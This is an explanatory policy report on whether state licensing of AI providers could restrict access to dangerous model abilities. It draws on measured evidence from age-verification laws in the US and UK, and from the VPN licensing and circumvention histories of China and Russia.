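# Can licensing providers restrict access to powerful AI models? Evidence from VPN permits, app-store removals and circumvention

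## What a provider licence controls and how to measure whether it works

A provider licence is state permission that a company must hold before it may offer a service. Banks and broadcasters need one in most countries. Some governments also require one from internet companies, including sellers of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a person's location by routing their traffic through a computer elsewhere. For artificial intelligence, the requirement would apply to companies that run or distribute AI models. Its purpose would be to keep dangerous abilities, such as skilled help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, from people who would use them to do harm. Licensing was proposed before the American bills of 2026 on the release of frontier models (the most capable of their time). In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency to license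 such models, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing body in their framework for AI legislation.

AI developers already use "licence" to mean a private document that sets out what other people may do with a model. Meta, for example, attaches one to the models it publishes. These licences rely on copyright and contract, and Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that they have much force. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, probably can't be copyrighted, and apart from suspending some accounts, no developer had pursued a violator for money or a court order. A provider licence does not share this weakness, because the state can fine or close a company that operates without one, whoever owns the weights. A 2024 report by the US National Telecommunications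 and Information Administration, which Henderson and Lemley quote, describes an option that combines the two kinds of licence. An agency would review and approve a developer's private licence before the developer released the weights. The agency's approval would bind the developer but would not make the licence any more binding on users.

A provider licence differs from a user permit such as a driving licence, which the police can enforce by punishing drivers who don't have one. Under a pure provider licence, users need no permit and commit no offence by going to an unlicensed company. Some governments add penalties for users, but the provider licence by itself restricts access only as far as companies agree, or can be forced, to withhold it.

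### The companies that a licence could cover

How much a company can withhold depends on where the model runs. A hosted model stays on its operator's computers, and users and their software receive only its answers. The operator can therefore close an account, refuse a whole country, search its logs for signs of misuse, or switch the model off for everybody on the day a regulator withdraws the licence. But a reseller can buy access where the operator allows it and sell that access to people the operator refuses to serve. A rival can also collect many of the model's answers and train its own model on them. Henderson and Lemley describe this technique, called distillation, as fairly easy once outsiders have any access to a model. Even with these gaps, the operator can act quickly against misuse it discovers.

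A provider licence cannot control who uses an open-weight model once the weights are published. Anyone who downloads the file and has enough hardware can run the model without contacting the developer again, so the developer has no account to close or usage logs to read. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, points out that after release a developer can neither patch the copies in circulation nor enforce safeguards on the people who hold them. It cites California's SB 1047, a bill the governor vetoed in 2024, as an example of legislation whose conditions open models could not have met. A licence that requires continuing control is therefore a ban on publishing open-weight models, and such a ban raises separate legal doubts in the United States. A licence that requires only a safety review before release could stop a first publication but could not recall a model already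 published.

A state could require a licence at several points between a model and its users. Licensing the developer gives the most control over a hosted model, which the developer usually also operates, and very little over a model whose weights are already public. The state could regain some control over public models by licensing inference providers, which are companies that run models, often other developers' open-weight models, and sell access to them. The largest open-weight models need more hardware than most people own, so many users rely on someone else's machines. Licensing inference providers would not affect users who run models on their own machines, or providers in countries that require no licence.

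A model host, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, stores weights for download. It can delete a model's page, which stops downloads from that page but doesn't remove existing copies elsewhere. Apple's and Google's app stores control which apps are easy to install on a phone, though most chatbots also have a website that opens in any browser. Cloud companies rent out the processors that inference providers and many developers depend on. They know who pays and roughly how much computing each customer uses, but ordinarily know much less about what the customer does with it. A rule for them would therefore work best as a backstop that bars them from renting large clusters to AI companies that lack the required licence.

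### Four measures and a worked example

People who argue about whether provider licensing works often use different numbers, which can be separated into four measures.

The provider compliance rate is the share of providers serving a market that obtain the licence or obey the order. It counts companies rather than users, so if eight of ten providers comply, the rate is 80%, even if the other two have most of the customers.

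The other measures count only people who want the restricted service. Suppose a town of 10,000 has 1,000 such people, all of whom could get the service before the restriction. Afterwards they divide as follows.

| What the person does | Number | What it counts towards |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 300 | Net reduction in access |
| Accepts a licensed alternative that lacks the restricted ability | 200 | Net reduction in access |
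| Still reaches the original service | 350 | Circumvention |
| Uses an unlicensed substitute that does the same job | 150 | Displacement |

The circumvention rate is the share who still reach that same service, here 35%. Displacement is the share who move to an unlicensed substitute, here 15%. The net reduction in access is the fall in the share who can get the restricted ability by any route, here 50%. It consists of the 300 who gave up and the 200 who settled for something less capable.

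If a pollster surveyed the whole town of 10,000 and found that 350 people had got round the restriction, the circumvention rate would be 3.5%. Those same 350 people are more than a third of those the restriction was aimed at, so a minister could truthfully cite the lower rate and an opponent the higher one. A circumvention rate can't be interpreted without its denominator, which published figures often leave out.

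The net reduction can mislead because it counts all 1,000 people equally. A restriction mostly adds friction, meaning cost, delay, skill or risk that makes access harder but not impossible, and friction deters the least motivated people first. Halving access is a large gain if the concern is casual misuse by many people, but if the concern is three people planning serious harm, they may well be among the 500 who still have access.

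### What happened when US states required age checks

The best measured example of such a restriction comes from pornography. In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with a substantial share of adult content to verify that visitors are at least 18, and other American states followed. Like provider licences, these laws put the duty and the fines on the company, and a visitor who finds another way in breaks no rule. Unlike licences, they don't require a site to apply for permission. The laws created something close to an experiment, because the states acted at different times and the two largest sites responded in opposite ways. Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana and blocked visitors from nearly every other state that passed a law. XVideos, which a Czech company runs, carried on as before.

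Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, used Google's public index of search interest to study how searches changed after age-verification laws took effect. For states with laws, they estimated what searches would have looked like without one, using earlier searches there and searches in states that had not yet acted. They measured the laws' effect as the gap between these estimates and the actual figures. After a first look at Louisiana, they publicly registered their hypotheses and method in advance so that they could not choose an analysis for its results. They departed from the plan in places, cutting the list of search terms to four and dropping a placebo test that proved unwieldy.

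Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51% against the estimate, while searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%, "VPN" by 23.6% and "porn" by 4.3%. To test how much their own choices affected these results, Lang and colleagues recomputed each one in 800 ways, varying the start dates, statistical techniques and groupings of states. The fall for Pornhub and the rise for XVideos appeared in about 98% of the variants, and the rise for VPNs in 81%. Every variant that showed the opposite change used the date a law passed instead of the date it took effect. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, gives the same headline figures.

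XVideos gained only about a third of the searches that Pornhub lost after the laws. Searches for Pornhub fell by 51% and searches for XVideos rose by 48%, but Pornhub had started with about three times as many. If Pornhub had 300 searches before the laws and XVideos had 100, they would have about 147 and 148 afterwards, and their combined total would be down by roughly a quarter. The two sites account for only about 40% of the market, so this is a rough guide to displacement.

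In Louisiana, Pornhub stayed open to anyone who proved their age through a fairly private state-backed system. The rise in VPN searches there was small, faded quickly and passed only one of the three statistical tests that Lang and colleagues applied. Evidence from one state proves little, but it does suggest that people go to less trouble to evade a rule when they have a tolerable legal alternative.

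Search data is a weak measure of circumvention. Someone who looks up "VPN" may never install one, someone with a bookmark doesn't need to search, and Google's data does not show users' ages, which matter for laws meant to protect minors. Google also locates people by their internet address, so a Texan whose VPN exits in Colorado is not counted in the Texas figures.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided this last problem by tracking devices. The measurement company Comscore pays a panel of about 550,000 American internet users to let it record their browsing, and it knows each device's home location even when a VPN is running. Of every 100 hours that panel members spent on the 25 leading adult sites before the restrictions, about 50 were on sites that never complied, and those hours continued. Another 30 continued on the restricted sites, 10 moved from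 restricted sites to noncompliant ones, and 10 ended.

The net reduction was therefore about 10%. The circumvention rate is 30% of all the time people had spent, or 59% of the time they had spent on sites that later imposed restrictions. The lower figure is relevant to the laws' effect on overall viewing, and the higher one to how well a block holds when a company imposes it. The higher figure is sobering for a licensing scheme, because more than half of the use continued despite the provider's own refusal.

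The 50 hours on sites that ignored the law belong under provider compliance, not circumvention or displacement, because those viewers did not have to get round anything or move to another site. A survey that asks people whether they have evaded a rule would miss these hours. Under an AI licence, the equivalent would be people who already use an open-weight model on a foreign service and would never notice the licence.

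The 30 hours is a somewhat uncertain estimate because Brown and colleagues infer VPN use from time spent on sites that should have been blocked, rather than observing it directly. Some of that time may have been spent looking at the blocking notice, although the figure did not fall over the following weeks, as it would be expected to if people were simply confused. The panel includes only adults, 87% of the devices are desktop computers, and Comscore cannot track private browsing. The evidence on minors is indirect and contradictory. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, but desktop computers in households with children showed a larger fall than those in households without.

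### VPN use in Britain since July 2025

The United Kingdom introduced a national version of the same duty on 25 July 2025, under its Online Safety Act, which the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) shows how much a provider compliance rate depends on which providers are counted. All ten of the most popular pornography sites had age checks. Of the top 100, 64 had checks and another ten had blocked British visitors instead, so 74 had complied. Among sites with little traffic, a quarter or less had checks. The top 100 drew only a little over a fifth of British visitors to adult sites, so counting them alone leaves out much of the market. Since January 2026 the number of top 100 sites with checks has fallen steadily, because visitors have moved to sites without checks and pushed those sites up the ranking. The compliance rate among the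 most popular providers can therefore fall without any company changing its policy.

Proton, a VPN company, told TechRadar's *VPN demand skyrockets in the UK as age verification checks are enforced* (2025) that British sign-ups began to climb at midnight, as the UK's age verification duty took effect. Downloads of VPN apps passed two million in August 2025 and were close to 800,000 a month by April 2026, according to figures from the commercial site Cybernews in Compare the Cloud's *UK age verification law drove VPN downloads above 800,000 a month*. Downloads are a poor measure of use because people delete apps, install several, or try one for an evening.

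Counts of daily users are a better measure, and the better evidence shows that the extra use has lasted. In July 2026 Ofcom published estimates of 1.2 million daily users before 25 July 2025 and 2.2 million in its latest analysis, with the higher level sustained. These estimates came from a different data supplier and replaced Ofcom's first figures, which suggested that most of the increase had faded. The Independent (2025) reported those first figures as about 650,000 daily users before the duty, over 1.4 million in mid-August and around 900,000 in November. The older figures are still in circulation. BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), a survey for the British government published one day before Ofcom's report, repeats the fall to 900,000.

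A million additional daily users doesn't give a circumvention rate, because the data don't show why anyone switched on a VPN or how many people wanted the restricted sites to begin with. Surveys of children come closer, but they need the same care with denominators as the example of the town of 10,000. BMG Research questioned 2,299 children aged 11 to 17. Of those who had got round an age check, 27% had used a tool that changes their apparent location; of all children, 10% had. Most of the evasion that children reported involved simple checks, which they got round by, for example, typing in a false date of birth. In a separate survey for Ofcom, 5% of children said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach content or features meant for older people. Children may well not admit such things to a researcher.

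Software on the children's own devices removes that difficulty. Ofcom monitored 701 children aged 8 to 14 for four weeks each and found that 8% opened a pornography site at least once, and 4% opened one that had no age check. That 4% is half of the children who opened any pornography site, although the software counted visits as short as one second, and some of those were surely accidental. Visits to adult sites overall fell by about a third, but that figure misses people who turned on a VPN before browsing. Ofcom concluded that the checks work on individual sites but not yet across the sector.

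### Kraakman's conditions for a successful gatekeeper

*Gatekeepers*, a 1986 article by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman, considers when the law should enlist third parties who can prevent misconduct by withholding their service. For example, an accountant can stop a fraud that depends on certified accounts by refusing to certify them. AI developers, model hosts, app stores and cloud companies are all potential gatekeepers of their customers' conduct. Kraakman set out four conditions for gatekeeper enforcement to succeed.

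Regulating a third party is justified only if practicable penalties on the wrongdoers fail to deter serious misconduct. Otherwise the state can punish the wrongdoers and leave the third party alone. Large-scale misuse of AI plausibly meets this condition, since the attacker may be anonymous, abroad or indifferent to prison, but much minor misuse does not.

A legal duty to screen customers adds little when a company already has strong reasons to do so, such as losing money or reputation whenever it serves a wrongdoer. The pornography sites had the opposite incentive. Ofcom found that an age check typically cost them only about six pence, while the sites that introduced checks lost many visitors and the advertising revenue they brought. AI companies have mixed incentives, because a catastrophe linked to their model would hurt them badly, but they also lose a little with every customer they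 turn away.

The gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever wrongdoers prefer and whatever other suppliers they can turn to. The American age laws failed on this point, as the 50 hours spent on sites that never complied show. For AI, whether gatekeepers can succeed depends on how good the unlicensed alternatives are. Nobel and colleagues cite an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. If a gap of that size holds for dangerous abilities too, perfect compliance by every hosted provider would delay access to those abilities by months, which would help little unless defenders used the time.

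Finally, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. A persistent regulator seems able to induce them to act. Ofcom opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, and 73% of the services then introduced age checks or blocked British visitors. But age checks overstate the prospects of an AI licence, because misconduct is harder for an AI provider to detect. An adult site only has to establish whether a visitor is old enough, often from a photograph of the face, while an AI provider has to judge what a customer intends. Henderson and Lemley point out that a phishing email can be word for word the same as an innocent one.

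## China's VPN permits and who gets past the blocks

When a person in Beijing opens a foreign news site without a VPN, the request includes the site's address. The Great Firewall, which filters traffic between China and the rest of the internet, can recognise the address and cut the connection. A VPN encrypts the request and sends it to a server in a place such as Tokyo or Los Angeles. The server fetches the page and returns it by the same route, so the firewall can detect only encrypted data passing to and from the server. Censors can still identify and block the VPN's servers, but the VPN company can then open new ones.

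VPNs let people reach blocked websites, but companies also use them to join their offices into one private network. A state that blocks websites therefore has strong reasons to control VPNs and strong reasons not to abolish them. China mostly tolerated VPNs until early 2015. Taipei Times (2015) reported that millions of people, from archaeologists to foreign investors, depended on them, and that new disruption was hindering astronomers looking for data and students applying to American universities. Licensing lets the state approve the providers that serve companies and outlaw those that serve everyone else.

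### The 2017 notice and the penalties

A 1996 State Council regulation allows networks in China to connect to foreign networks only through the state's international channels. The police may fine anyone who uses another channel up to 15,000 yuan, about $2,100. The regulation doesn't mention VPNs, and for about twenty years the police seldom, if ever, applied it to people who merely used one.

On 17 January 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a notice aimed at VPN sellers, which China Justice Observer's *Notice on Cleaning Up and Regulating the Internet Access Service Market* (2017) lists as still valid. Global Voices' *China Officially Outlaws Unauthorised VPNs* (2017) quotes its key clause, which bars anyone from setting up or renting private lines, including VPNs, to do business across the border without the ministry's approval. The ministry also ordered telecommunications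 carriers to check who was renting their lines and why, and to refuse servers, internet addresses and bandwidth to data-centre and internet-access businesses without a licence. That made the carriers gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense. According to South China Morning Post's *China tightens Great Firewall by declaring unauthorised VPN services illegal*, the approval requirement made most VPN providers illegal, and the ministry set itself a deadline of 31 March 2018 to remove them.

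Companies could still use VPNs legally. In July 2017 the ministry denied press reports of a coming block on VPNs and told a Chinese news site that trading firms and multinationals could rent them from authorised carriers, according to The Diplomat's *China Clarifies Reports of VPN Ban* (2017). People who wanted to read a blocked newspaper at home had no such option. The state was unlikely to approve services designed to get people past the firewall, so compliance among consumer VPN providers was bound to be close to zero. The licence requirement therefore worked as a ban on consumer VPNs. The state had to enforce it through blocking, prosecution and pressure on other companies, such as Apple, which removed VPN apps from its Chinese store in 2017.

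Selling VPNs without a licence can be a crime in China. A court in Dongguan sentenced Deng Jiewei to nine months in prison for selling VPN software that had earned about 14,000 yuan, a case that became public in 2017. In December of that year, a court in Guangxi sentenced Wu Xiangyang, who had run a much larger business, to five and a half years and fined him 500,000 yuan. These two cases don't show how likely a seller is to go to prison, and China publishes no national count that would.

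Users long faced almost no risk of punishment. *The Impact of Media Censorship* (Chen and Yang, 2018) reports that police had charged no one for browsing blocked sites before the notice. That has changed. The Epoch Times' *4年前翻牆也被罰 中共被指無法律依據* (2026) reports that police in Ningde, Fujian, penalised a man named Gong in July 2024 for viewing foreign websites through a VPN in 2020. The newspaper is fiercely hostile to the Chinese government, and its headline relays a complaint that the penalty had no legal basis. One case can't show how common such penalties are, but the four-year delay suggests that police can act on old records.

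### Censorship as a tax

Few people in China used a VPN even in the years when users had little to fear. The political scientist Margaret Roberts, in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017), explained this by comparing censorship to a tax. A VPN costs some money, takes effort to find and install, and slows the connection. People who badly want blocked content accept this, but most others switch to a similar Chinese service that needs no VPN. Roberts pointed out that about as many people regularly posted on Twitter with a location in mainland China as in Hong Kong, where Twitter was open, although the mainland had around 100 times as many internet users.

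She calls this kind of censorship friction, as distinct from fear (the threat of punishment) and flooding (distraction with other material). Her book *Censored* (2018) argues that friction often serves a government better than fear, because a threat has to be visible to work and so draws attention to what it forbids. In one of her experiments, people who saw a block notice when they tried to open an online article were more likely to keep looking for information on the topic, and afterwards supported internet regulation less. A page that loads slowly or not at all looks like an ordinary fault, so people give up without thinking about the government.

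Roberts's 2015 survey covered urban residents. Some 60% had ever used the internet, and 52% of those users knew that the firewall existed and that there were ways round it. Only 5% of everyone surveyed had ever got past it, equivalent to about 8% of internet users and about 16% of those who knew that evasion was possible. So roughly five in six of the people who knew had never tried, or never succeeded. Those who hadn't tried mostly said that they had no need to, didn't know how or found it too much bother, and very few mentioned fear.

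People who got past the firewall were younger, richer and better educated than the rest, and more likely to know English, to have travelled abroad and to follow international politics. Roberts therefore calls the firewall a regressive tax. This pattern suits a government that worries about mass opinion, because it separates a small, well-informed group from the public that the group would need to persuade. It would be much less suitable for an AI regulator who fears a few skilled attackers.

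### Free VPNs for students in Beijing

In an experiment that began in November 2015, Chen and Yang tested whether cost and inconvenience alone keep people from using VPNs. They recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two universities in Beijing, one among the best in China and the other ranked somewhat lower. They set aside the 331 who already used a tool to get past the firewall, who made up 22% of the sample at the first university and 3.4% at the second. They randomly chose two-thirds of the remaining 1,476 and gave them 18 months of free access to a premium VPN that normally cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. With the students' knowledge, the service recorded which foreign sites they visited under an anonymous number.

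Only 53% of the students activated the free VPN, even after six reminders. In the same draw, 86% of those who won a subscription to a Chinese video site activated it within a week, so low interest in free gifts can't explain the VPN figure. Some of those who did activate the VPN soon stopped using it. Of the active users who received no further encouragement, fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news. Out of every 100 students with a free VPN and nothing more, about 46 used it actively and perhaps two became regular readers of foreign news. The active users spent an average of 79 minutes a day on foreign sites, mainly Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter.

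Chen and Yang also encouraged a random subset of the students to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters about blocked outlets, which had almost no effect on reading. For the next two months they added quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which students could find only through the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Reading of that site rose to 5.6 minutes a week. After the payments ended, the encouraged students read it for 4.4 minutes a week more than the others, and the difference lasted for the remaining 14 months of the study. When the free subscription ran out, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep it, at a discounted $4.50 a month. The newly exposed students had also learned more about censored events, trusted their government less and were more likely to plan graduate study abroad.

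The students had apparently undervalued something they had never tried, and a few weeks of small payments changed that. Chen and Yang conclude that the censorship is robust because demand is low, but fragile because demand can rise. Their simulation suggests that the system could withstand giving free VPNs to many more students, but not giving all of them the same encouragement.

The experiment measured demand among students who did not already have a tool for getting past the firewall. It left out the most eager students, so these percentages are not circumvention rates. The sample was also young and well educated, and 1,490 of the 1,807 students came from one of the most liberal universities in the country. Interest in foreign news was probably even lower elsewhere, though Chen and Yang found that the experience changed students from less privileged backgrounds the most.

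### The Instagram block of 2014

Blocking something people use every day has very different results from blocking something they have never had, as with Chen and Yang's students. On 29 September 2014, during the protests in Hong Kong, China suddenly blocked Instagram, which had been open and popular. Roberts and William Hobbs, another political scientist, collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October by people who had tagged a place in mainland China. Their sample contained an average of 6,368 such people a day before the block and 3,376 afterwards, or 53% as many.

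That is a circumvention rate of roughly 53%. The denominator is a good one because everyone in it had shown they wanted Instagram by using it. The rate is close to the 59% of viewing time that continued at American pornography sites after the sites themselves shut visitors out. It is also more than ten times the share of urban residents who said in a survey the following year that they had ever got past the firewall. However, posts with a location come from a small, unrepresentative minority of users, and some of those who carried on must already have had a VPN.

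Judging by app store downloads, many people in China looked for a way around the Instagram block. VPN Express was the 1,229th most downloaded iPhone app in China the day before the block and the sixth most downloaded the day it began. By a rough calculation that depends on how many Instagram users tag their location, between 8 and 16 million people kept using Instagram from behind the firewall.

Once Instagram users had a VPN, they could also reach every other blocked site. New Twitter accounts from mainland China rose by more than 600% on the day of the block. Almost 80% of the accounts these newcomers first followed belonged to entertainers and athletes. But views of Chinese Wikipedia pages that the firewall specifically blocked, mostly on political subjects, also rose by about 160,000 that day. Among Twitter users discussing the death of the imprisoned dissident Liu Xiaobo in 2017, about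 three times as many had joined in the week after the block as normal sign-up rates would predict. Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. The block succeeded in cutting Instagram use nearly in half, but it also led many apolitical people to learn how to get around the firewall, which they would otherwise have had no reason to do.

Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect to be strongest when a block is sudden, when the blocked service has no good substitute and when evasion carries little risk of punishment. China blocked Google gradually, slowing the search engine for about four years before blocking it fully in 2014, which may have allowed users to drift to Chinese alternatives. The state could also counter the gateway effect by tightening the firewall. VPN companies began to report trouble in November 2014, and by January 2015 the firewall had become much harder to cross. Nobody outside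 the government knows whether the Instagram rush prompted the tightening.

All three conditions matter for AI licensing. A regulator who refuses to license a model before release blocks something that nobody relies on yet. A regulator who withdraws a licence from a model that millions use at work would be repeating the Instagram block, and would probably do best to ensure that a similarly useful licensed model was available the same day.

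### The lockdowns of 2020

Demand can also jump without any new blocks. On 23 January 2020 China sealed off Wuhan to contain COVID-19, while official news about the disease was slow and incomplete. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, counted people who posted on Twitter in Chinese with a location in mainland China. The number rose to as much as 1.4 times its earlier level and settled about 10% above it after the lockdown. In Hubei, the province around Wuhan, Twitter activity doubled and was still at that level 30 days later.

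If the 10% holds for the estimated 3.2 million people in China who already used Twitter, about 320,000 joined because of the crisis. That is a small number for a country of 1.4 billion, but a year later, 88 to 90% of the mainland accounts that had begun to follow foreign news agencies, Chinese citizen journalists or activists during the lockdown were still following them. All of these groups saw a larger rise in followers from the mainland than from Hong Kong, where Twitter was open.

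Chang and colleagues also argue that a crisis leads people living under censorship to look up old forbidden subjects as well as the crisis itself. During the lockdown, views of Chinese Wikipedia's pages on the country's past leaders rose by 42% relative to the rest of Chinese Wikipedia. By the same measure, views fell in Russian and Persian but rose by 21% in German and 17% in Italian, so some of the Chinese increase may reflect people stuck at home with time to read. Views of the previously blocked pages also rose, by 15%, which strengthens the argument. However, these figures include Chinese speakers abroad, because Wikipedia records the language of a page and not the reader's country.

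### Counting people who have a reason to lie

Published estimates of VPN use in China count different things, and most are old. The largest absolute figure comes from Xiao Qiang, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and is reported in *Dissidents v censors*, an article that appears to date from the protests of late 2022.

| Date of estimate | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
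| 2010 | About 3% | Internet users who regularly buy a tool | Chen and Yang |
| 2012 | 1–8% | Internet users who regularly buy a tool | Chen and Yang |
| 2015 | 5% | Urban residents who had ever got past the firewall | *Censored* |
| November 2015 | 22% and 3.4% | Student volunteers at two Beijing universities who were using a tool | Chen and Yang |
| Early 2020 | About 2 million | Daily VPN users | *Dissidents v censors* |
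| Late 2022 | About 10 million | Daily VPN users | *Dissidents v censors* |

Ten million is only about 1% of China's internet users at the time, but the figure is for a single day, and many more people may use a VPN once a month. Xiao's estimate implies a fivefold rise in under three years. That is hard to reconcile with a lasting increase of 10% on Twitter, unless most of the new users went to other sites or arrived after 2020. A count of VPN users also doesn't show which foreign services they want, which now include AI models.

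Surveys probably put the figure too low, because the police can fine people for using an unlicensed VPN and the interviewer may have the respondent's name or phone number. Some users will deny it and others will decline to take part. The finding that few people stay behind the firewall out of fear has the same weakness, because frightened respondents might say instead that VPNs are a bother.

Researchers can check for this with a list experiment. They give half the respondents four harmless statements and ask only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% must agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed a personal view. Chen and Yang used this method at the start of their study to ask about trust in the central government. It put distrust at 69.7%, close to the 68.9% from direct questions,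 so the students seem to have answered frankly. But this is weak evidence that people would answer a survey on VPN use frankly today, because the study was done in 2015, the question was about an opinion rather than an offence, and the researchers had promised to destroy the data if officials asked for it.

Later evidence suggests that the crackdown has worked, at least on ordinary users. *Leaked Documents Show the Success of China’s VPN Crackdown* (ChinaFile, 2026), by Jessica Batke and Laura Edelson, reports that VPNs have become harder for the average person to get. The crackdown has also made it harder for outsiders to estimate how many people still use them.

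### Enforcement against users in 2026

Since September 2026, universities, hospitals and government offices in several provinces have targeted VPN users themselves. China Digital Times' *【立此存照】“使用即违法”* (2026) lists dated cases taken from an X account that publishes material sent in from China. Many entries reproduce an official notice or a public tender, but others rest on one person's claim, and the list can't show how typical the cases are.

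In October an insurance school at a Beijing university warned students that any use of a circumvention tool is illegal, and that they could lose a scholarship, a postgraduate place or a government job if it went on their record. It told them not to install one even to find academic papers. An institute in Hangzhou applied the same rule to foreign SIM cards, which give access to blocked sites through roaming. A medical university in Guangxi circulated the case of a student who had repeatedly got past the firewall and sent screenshots to a dormitory chat group. The student received 12 months' probation and a mark on file.

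Institutions are also buying monitoring systems. A college in Yiwu awarded a 170,000-yuan contract (about $24,000) for a system to look up each account's cross-border browsing, profile the user and recognise at least 200 services that sell access to foreign proxy servers. China Digital Times' *【CDT周报】第292期* (2026) concludes from such tenders that the emphasis seems to be moving from blocking to investigating and catching people.

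Unlike the 2017 notice, these measures work through fear. They weaken the third condition for a gateway effect, because a person who suddenly loses a favourite service now has to weigh the risk of a disciplinary record against getting the service back. Roberts's experiments give some reason to expect resentment, since visible censorship made people more curious and less supportive. Nobody has tested whether that still holds when a student's career is at stake.

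The monitoring also affects people who have not evaded the blocks. In October, a student in Zhejiang reported that they had no VPN and had used the campus network only to visit an English exam's website and, for a visa application, the Australian and New Zealand immigration sites. The school called the student in for a talk about visiting sensitive foreign websites.

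## Russia's VPN rules: from asking providers to comply to blocking them

Russia's rules for VPN companies were at first milder than China's. Companies could sell to the general public without prior approval, but they had to stop their Russian customers from reaching sites that the state had blocked. The rule resembled a provider licence because companies that refused to comply would lose the Russian market.

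### The 2017 law and the ten letters of 2019

The law took effect on 1 November 2017. It required VPN providers to filter their Russian users' traffic against the list of banned sites, according to *Russia has spent a decade trying to stop people from bypassing internet* (2026), a history of the restrictions by Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet based in Latvia. If a provider refused, the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, could order telecommunications operators to block it. The law exempted the authorities, as well as companies that needed unrestricted access for technical reasons, so businesses could keep their private networks.

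Global Voices (2019) observed that the condition defeats the purpose of a VPN, which people mostly use to open blocked sites. A provider that complied would be selling Russians a product without the feature they wanted.

Roskomnadzor did little with the law until late March 2019, when it wrote to ten popular providers and gave them 30 working days to connect their systems to its blocklist. Fortune (2019) names the ten. Only Kaspersky Secure Connection, owned by a Russian cybersecurity firm, agreed. NordVPN, ExpressVPN, Hola VPN and six others did not. The compliance rate was therefore 10% overall and zero among the foreign companies, though it covers only the providers Roskomnadzor chose to contact. TechRadar's *VPN services reject Russian government requirements* counts 12 refusals, which would lower the rate to about 8%.

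Meduza's *Russian censorship agency threatens to block VPN services ‘within a month’* (2019) reports that Roskomnadzor's head, Alexander Zharov, complained that the nine companies had not answered and had even announced on their websites that they would not follow Russian law. Most of the refusing companies also removed their servers from Russia, which left the regulator no equipment to seize. They lost little by doing so, because customers can't use a server inside Russia to get past the country's blocks. A company without Russian offices, staff or servers could lose only its Russian customers, and many of those would have left anyway if it had started filtering.

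### Blocking services one at a time

Zharov threatened to block the nine within a month, but Roskomnadzor had a poor record at blocking. In 2018 it tried to shut off the messaging app Telegram by blocking more than 15 million internet addresses belonging to Google's and Amazon's cloud services. This hurt Russian businesses that rented those services, and many people could still open Telegram. Mediazona's *Russia's internet censorship in 2026* (2026) reports that the attempt also broke water boilers that depended on the blocked addresses.

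The government responded with a "sovereign internet" law, which took effect on 1 November 2019. It required every telecommunications operator to install filtering equipment that Roskomnadzor could control centrally. The regulator could then filter traffic as it saw fit, without relying on hundreds of operators to carry out its orders.

For several years it used this power sparingly against VPNs. The journalist Kolomychenko (2026) writes in *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making* that officials assumed only a handful of determined people would bother to evade the blocks. That was true until 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine and blocked Instagram and Facebook. Russians installed VPN apps ten times as often that year as the year before, according to a commentary from CEPA, an American policy institute. Hobbs and Roberts found the same gateway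 effect, on a much smaller scale, after China blocked Instagram. CEPA adds that the state left some foreign platforms open for a while, so people used them to teach one another how to reach the blocked ones.

In 2023 Roskomnadzor stepped up its efforts to block individual services. Foreign products designed for privacy, such as Windscribe and Cloudflare WARP, stopped working reliably. New services designed for Russian conditions replaced them, many built by emigrant Russian programmers who usually release an update soon after each new block. Informal networks, in which people share a connection with those they know, also grew.

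The blocking therefore drove out large companies that had a reputation to protect and might one day have negotiated, and left the market to suppliers whose whole business is to defy the regulator. An AI regulator that blocked the best-known foreign models could end up with a similar market.

### How a filter recognises a VPN

The simplest filter blocks the addresses of known VPN servers, as China's does, but it works only until the provider opens new ones. A more powerful method detects the protocol, the rules that a user's device and a VPN server follow to set up their encrypted connection. Encryption hides the content of the messages, but the opening exchange of a standard protocol follows a fixed, public format. The messages come in a known order, and some have a characteristic length or begin with the same few bytes. The filter compares each new connection with a record of this pattern,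 called a signature. One signature can block connections to thousands of servers unknown to the regulator. Filters can also use indirect clues, such as a user appearing to be in different places.

The Record's 2024 article *Apple reportedly removes 25 VPN services from Russian App Store* describes two large waves of blocking in August and September 2023 that hit three widely used protocols, WireGuard, OpenVPN and IPSec. CEPA's commentary dates the move to protocol blocking to after 2024, but The Record published closer to the events and named the months, so large-scale protocol blocking more likely began in 2023.

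Signatures work poorly against protocols whose traffic resembles ordinary encrypted browsing. Kolomychenko reports that Roskomnadzor has no way to deal with the newest of these protocols and that its equipment is close to capacity. A regulator that blocked all traffic that looked even slightly suspicious would also block many connections unrelated to VPNs.

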